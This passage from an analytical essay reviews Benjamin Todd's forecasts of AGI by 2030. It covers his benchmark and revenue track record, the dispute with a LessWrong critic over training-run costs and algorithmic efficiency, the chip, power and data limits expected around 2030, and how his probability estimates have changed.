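Even instant coding would only double the engineer's output. But if AI also made the other half of the job twice as fast, output would rise to about 3.3 times its original level. Past a certain point, a small improvement at messy work raises output more than any further improvement at coding.

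In this scenario, progress eventually slows for economic reasons as well. Once AI has automated the checkable tasks, revenue from AI stops growing, free models become as good as any paid model, and companies can no longer justify spending more on research.

Todd's main reply is that *AI is improving at messy work too*, from a lower base. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier and less messy tasks in its set. Scores have also risen quickly on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. In a March 2026 test by *The New York Times*, most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said in January 2026 that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and then turned to garbage. By May he said agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months.

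However, Todd thinks a model that can do year-long coding tasks could probably do messier work lasting only several days or weeks, which he says would not quite be AGI. On his trend line, such a model arrives in late 2029. The benchmark trend alone therefore doesn't quite reach AGI by 2030. Reaching it by then would also require AI to speed up AI research, or some further acceleration.

He also points to revenue, which he considers the hardest benchmark to game. Spending on frontier AI tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. This is strong evidence that AI is useful, since companies rarely pay so much for something that doesn't work. It is weaker evidence against the scenario above, because excellent tools would also earn a great deal in that scenario until they had taken over the checkable work.

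His last reply is that raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% turns a 20-step task from a likely failure into a likely success. The same arithmetic applies to the time horizon. If a month's work is a chain of 56 three-hour tasks, a model needs to succeed at each one 99.6% of the time to finish the month with 80% reliability. Models now succeed at each one 80% of the time, so failures would have to become about 50 times rarer. That might happen quickly, but the calculation only counts mistakes in carrying out a known procedure, and a month of research can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong question, even if every step was done correctly.

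### How Todd's forecasts turned out

In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel, so there is a record to check. His review compares these forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
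| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Frontier AI revenue, annualised | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | 7% chance by end of 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd thinks his time-horizon forecast is on track and that his revenue forecast is the only one that may have been too optimistic. Progress on both benchmarks was much faster than he forecast.

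He gives two main explanations. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how few steps may separate a very low score from a high one. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

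This is a good answer to the charge of hype, at least for benchmarks, but the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is slightly overstated. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. Others overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, AI 2027. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

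Todd also correctly predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Capabilities have improved faster than he forecast without much effect on the wider economy, which someone who distrusts benchmarks would also have predicted.

### From test scores to real work

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to find, and some of it has been poor. In 2025 Todd cited a study in which an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% more productive at finding new materials. A reader who worked in the field warned that the figure covered only the best researchers and that the study's estimate for new prototypes was closer to 20%. Todd thought even the lower figures were meaningful. MIT later investigated the paper and said it had "no confidence" in the data or the research, and Todd removed the study and explained why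 in a note. Bouchard's posts relied on contrary workplace evidence, including a METR study in which an AI assistant made programmers 19% less productive.

Better evidence arrived in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR included tasks that call for judgement in its latest tests. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

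The result on philosophical arguments poses a problem for Todd's suggestion that AI could help models learn business strategy or writing by grading their answers. He reasons that judging a strategy is easier than inventing one. But the method needs graders with good judgement, and in METR's test people were still better judges than AI.

Todd accepts that AI performs better on tests than in jobs. He writes that AI still can't do most jobs, because they involve projects lasting weeks or years, coordination with other people, and tasks that are new, are poorly defined or need very high reliability. He and the sceptics disagree mainly about how fast that gap will close.

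Sceptics can now accept that AI is progressing rapidly on benchmarks and still doubt that it will transform work quickly. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Even if the time horizon doubles, that does little to settle the doubt, because METR measures the horizon mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

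But Todd's argument only needs AI to speed up AI research, not to do every job, and much of that research is coding and experiments with measurable results. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably explained most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of what it saw was open to several interpretations. Even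 so, the assessment supports Todd's forecast better than another record benchmark score would, because it concerns research that a company actually carried out.

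## Can computing power grow fast enough?

Todd's forecast depends on the compute used for AI continuing to grow several-fold a year until at least 2028. Much of his urgency comes from his belief that this growth will slow soon afterwards. Critics have questioned how much a large enough training run would cost and how much better algorithms can help companies do more with the compute they can afford.

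### A $6 billion run or a $360 billion cluster?

In March 2025 Todd wrote that Google, Microsoft, Meta and others were spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters of chips that could train a "GPT-6-sized" model in 2028. The next month a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, put the price at $360 billion. The commenter was very probably Vladimir Nesov, who made the same argument about Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips in other comments that month.

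Each GPT generation has traditionally used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model two generations later would take 2 × 10²⁹. The critic worked out how many racks of Rubin Ultra chips could do that much in four months at 40% of their peak speed:

```
one rack: 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 40% × 10.5 million seconds
          ≈ 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP
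2 × 10^29 / 6.7 × 10^24 ≈ 30,000 racks
30,000 racks × $12 million = $360 billion
```

Todd replied that he was counting effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms and grows about 500-fold per generation. On that basis, he expected the training run to cost $6 billion in 2028. A footnote to his article gives the run's size as 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the critic's figure, and the cluster's cost as about $60 billion.

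Most of the sixtyfold gap between $6 billion and $360 billion therefore comes from differences in what was being priced, not from hardware prices. The critic assumed a run ten times larger and priced the whole cluster, while Todd priced only the part of the cluster's working life that the run would use, which accounts for another factor of ten. At the critic's prices, a cluster for Todd's smaller run would cost $36 billion, less than Todd's own estimate for the cluster. Both figures are "tens of billions", so Todd's sentence was correct on his definition of a GPT generation. But anyone who counted generations in the usual way would have expected a much larger model.

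Later estimates favour Todd's figure for 2028. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) expects the largest training run for a 2028 model to use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and does not expect 2 × 10²⁹ until 2031. He assumes developers will train with less precise numbers, which lets the same chips do at least twice as many operations. In his October 2026 revision for 80,000 Hours, Todd dropped the "GPT-6" label and now says the clusters could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, though his footnote still says 1,000 times. The difference matters because Nesov thinks the largest models of 2026 had already used about 60 times GPT-4's compute.

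Todd and the critic disagreed more about "GPT-8", which Todd had said would require trillions of dollars. The critic estimated $450 trillion, about four times the world's annual output, even after assuming that chips would become eight times cheaper. Todd had in mind a couple of trillion in 2034, with algorithms improving in the meantime. He put GPT-6 at $6 billion in 2028 and GPT-7 at $130 billion in 2031. Spending grows about 22-fold over those three years, so cheaper chips and better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 23 in a 500-fold increase.

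### Do algorithmic gains compound?

The critic doubted that algorithms could keep contributing so much, arguing that many improvements help only with particular abilities or rely on a kind of data that runs out as models grow. Others look better than they are because researchers compare models partway through training. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as training ends, and an apparent saving in compute can vanish by the time they finish. The critic gave an example from a paper on the OLMo 2 model, but conceded that it was "kind of a toy case".

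One improvement that does last, in the critic's view, is the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Overall, the critic thought that gains of only about 1.5-fold a year would survive across very large increases in scale. Todd assumes threefold:

```
Todd:    (4 × 3)^5   ≈ 250,000 times GPT-4's effective compute after five years
critic:  (4 × 1.5)^5 ≈ 7,800 times
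```

The critic's total is 32 times smaller than Todd's, but at the critic's rate, the 300,000-fold increase that Todd expects by about 2028 would still take only seven years instead of five. That holds only if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year until 2030, about when Todd expects that growth to slow.

Todd did not contest the technical points. He said it still seemed important to count some algorithmic progress, but that the criticisms of Epoch AI's studies were "getting outside of my expertise". He saw his role as bringing together what experts say, and thought it would be good to see the critiques written up and discussed. One of the two growth rates in his forecast therefore rested on studies that he could not personally defend.

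Researchers have since produced estimates that mostly match or exceed his. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, equivalent to roughly threefold to fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated about sixfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 8 million-fold in five years.

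But high averages do not answer the critic, who expected many improvements to fade at much larger scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* addresses that objection more directly. It found that most of the innovations tested gave small savings that stayed the same at any scale, adding up to less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that save more as compute increases, which weakens the critic's objection. It is also a problem for Todd, who multiplies compute and efficiency as if they were independent. If efficiency depends on scale, a slowdown in compute will slow efficiency gains too.

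### The limits Todd expects

Todd himself argues that compute can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. In 2025 he put money first among the obstacles, but by 2026 he considered chips the bigger problem. He thinks that training runs a hundred times larger than those planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, more than the Apollo programme, but that AI companies might earn enough to pay for them.

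TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. In 2025 Todd thought it could comfortably make five times as many, because its most advanced factories were still mostly making chips for phones. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, which leaves room for one more doubling. After that, TSMC has to build new factories, and those need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Even at maximum output, it might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute grows by about 56% a year (Todd rounds this to 50%), compared with the three- to fivefold growth of recent years.

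Electricity is another constraint. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 even if chip sales stay level, and ten times as many chips would need 40%. RAND, an American research organisation, expects AI to need about 8% by 2028. Building enough power stations is possible, but regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it.

The supply of researchers is harder to measure. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady algorithmic progress needs more and more researchers. Todd thinks their number can keep growing quickly until the end of the decade, and that growth will then slow unless AI can take over some of their work. Slower growth in compute would also hold back their research, because they could run fewer experiments.

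Todd no longer worries much about training data, but Nesov does. A 2028 model of the size Nesov describes would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or other data), but perhaps only 200 trillion unique tokens exist. Developers could train on the same data about twice and compensate by making the model larger. By 2031, they would have to train on it about four times.

### How much would progress slow?

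Todd's answer in 2025 contained what looks like an arithmetical mistake. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, progress equal to the step between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would need more than 14 years, up from 2.5. But two quantities that each grow by 50% multiply to 2.25-fold growth:

```
leap:           (3 × 3)^2.5 ≈ 243 times more effective compute
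at 2.25 a year: log(243) / log(2.25) ≈ 6.8 years
at 1.5 a year:  log(243) / log(1.5) ≈ 13.5 years
```

The calculation gives about 14 years only if the 50% applies once, to the two combined. The correct answer is about seven years, so he overstated the slowdown by about a factor of two.

Todd's 2026 estimates are milder and more defensible. If only compute growth slows, he expects progress that recently took two years to take three to five. It would take a little over three years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and five if that rate fell to about 1.7-fold, which is plausible if algorithmic gains depend on growing compute. If the research workforce also stops growing quickly, he expects the same progress to take five to seven years.

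Nesov projects a similar slowdown in pretraining. He expects the improvement between the 2028 and 2031 models to be about 1.5 times smaller than the one between the 2026 and 2028 models, and to take three years instead of two. At that pace, two years' worth of earlier progress would take about four and a half years, towards the upper end of Todd's range of three to five. Nesov leaves out new algorithmic advances, which could arrive at any time. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts similar timing, with training compute growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031 and then little faster than chips improve in value for money. The critics who question Todd on cost therefore largely agree with him that growth in compute will slow around 2030.

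### Could revenue lift the limits?

Todd's main reason to think the slowdown might come later is revenue. If frontier AI revenue triples every year, it will take a little over four years to reach $10 trillion, the level he associates with AI that can do most remote work. At the 5.5-fold annual rate of the first nine months of 2026, it would take about 2.7 years. The $10 trillion figure is a rough guess. It is just under a tenth of the world's output, while white-collar workers earn about a quarter of it.

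With trillions of dollars in revenue, companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity, which is a small part of the cost of running AI. They could also finance far more chip factories, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years. But a factory takes about two years to build, and ASML would have to expand as well. If revenue reached the trillions in 2028 or 2029, most of the extra chips would probably not arrive until after 2030, so the money seems more likely to shorten a slowdown than to prevent one.

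Revenue also depends on chips, because companies need them to serve customers. Todd estimates that total compute for training and running AI grows threefold a year. Once that growth slows to 1.5-fold, revenue can keep tripling only if revenue per unit of compute doubles every year. More efficient models might make that possible for a time.

The argument is also somewhat circular, because AI has to become capable enough to earn trillions before that money can pay for the compute that would make it more capable. Nesov described this dependence in April 2025, arguing that investment would surge if agents became reliable enough to automate AI research, but could otherwise stall for years at around $100 billion per training system. Agents have since become useful enough for revenue to grow faster than threefold, which favours Todd, although they do not yet meet Nesov's standard.

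### From 50:50 to 40, 30 and 30

In March 2025 Todd gave roughly even odds to AI having transformative effects by about 2030 and to a marked slowdown. He said his estimate for the first varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In October 2026 he gave 40% to the fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which AGI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long wait. These figures assume no major pause, and he said they can easily move by 25 percentage points. Both times he called it overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%.

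His estimate could have dropped from 50% to 40% without his becoming more sceptical, because less time remained before the end of 2030. A 50% chance over nearly six years works out to about 11% a year, and the same yearly chance over the remaining four years and a bit gives 40%. But AI had since progressed faster than he forecast, which would normally raise the estimate. His stricter definition of AGI may have lowered it again.

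Todd says that if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, the chance of reaching that point each year will fall substantially. His probabilities show little sign of such a fall before 2036. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2030, the implied yearly chances are:

```
fast:    40% over 4.2 years                       ≈ 11% a year
medium:  30% out of the remaining 60%, over 5 years ≈ 13% a year
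```

If the fast scenario ends in 2029 instead, the yearly chance falls from about 15% to 11%. If the yearly chance then halved after 2030, to match the slowdown he describes, the medium scenario would get only about 16%. He gives that scenario a higher probability because he thinks that if AI is already close to automating coding by 2029, even slower progress could get it there in the early 2030s.

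The 40% estimate depends on how fast compute and algorithms improve before 2030, and very little on what happens to them afterwards. Someone who accepts the critic's figure of 1.5-fold gains should therefore lower it. Those who only doubt that progress will slow after 2030 need not change the 40%, but can give more weight to AGI arriving in the later 2030s and less to it taking much longer.
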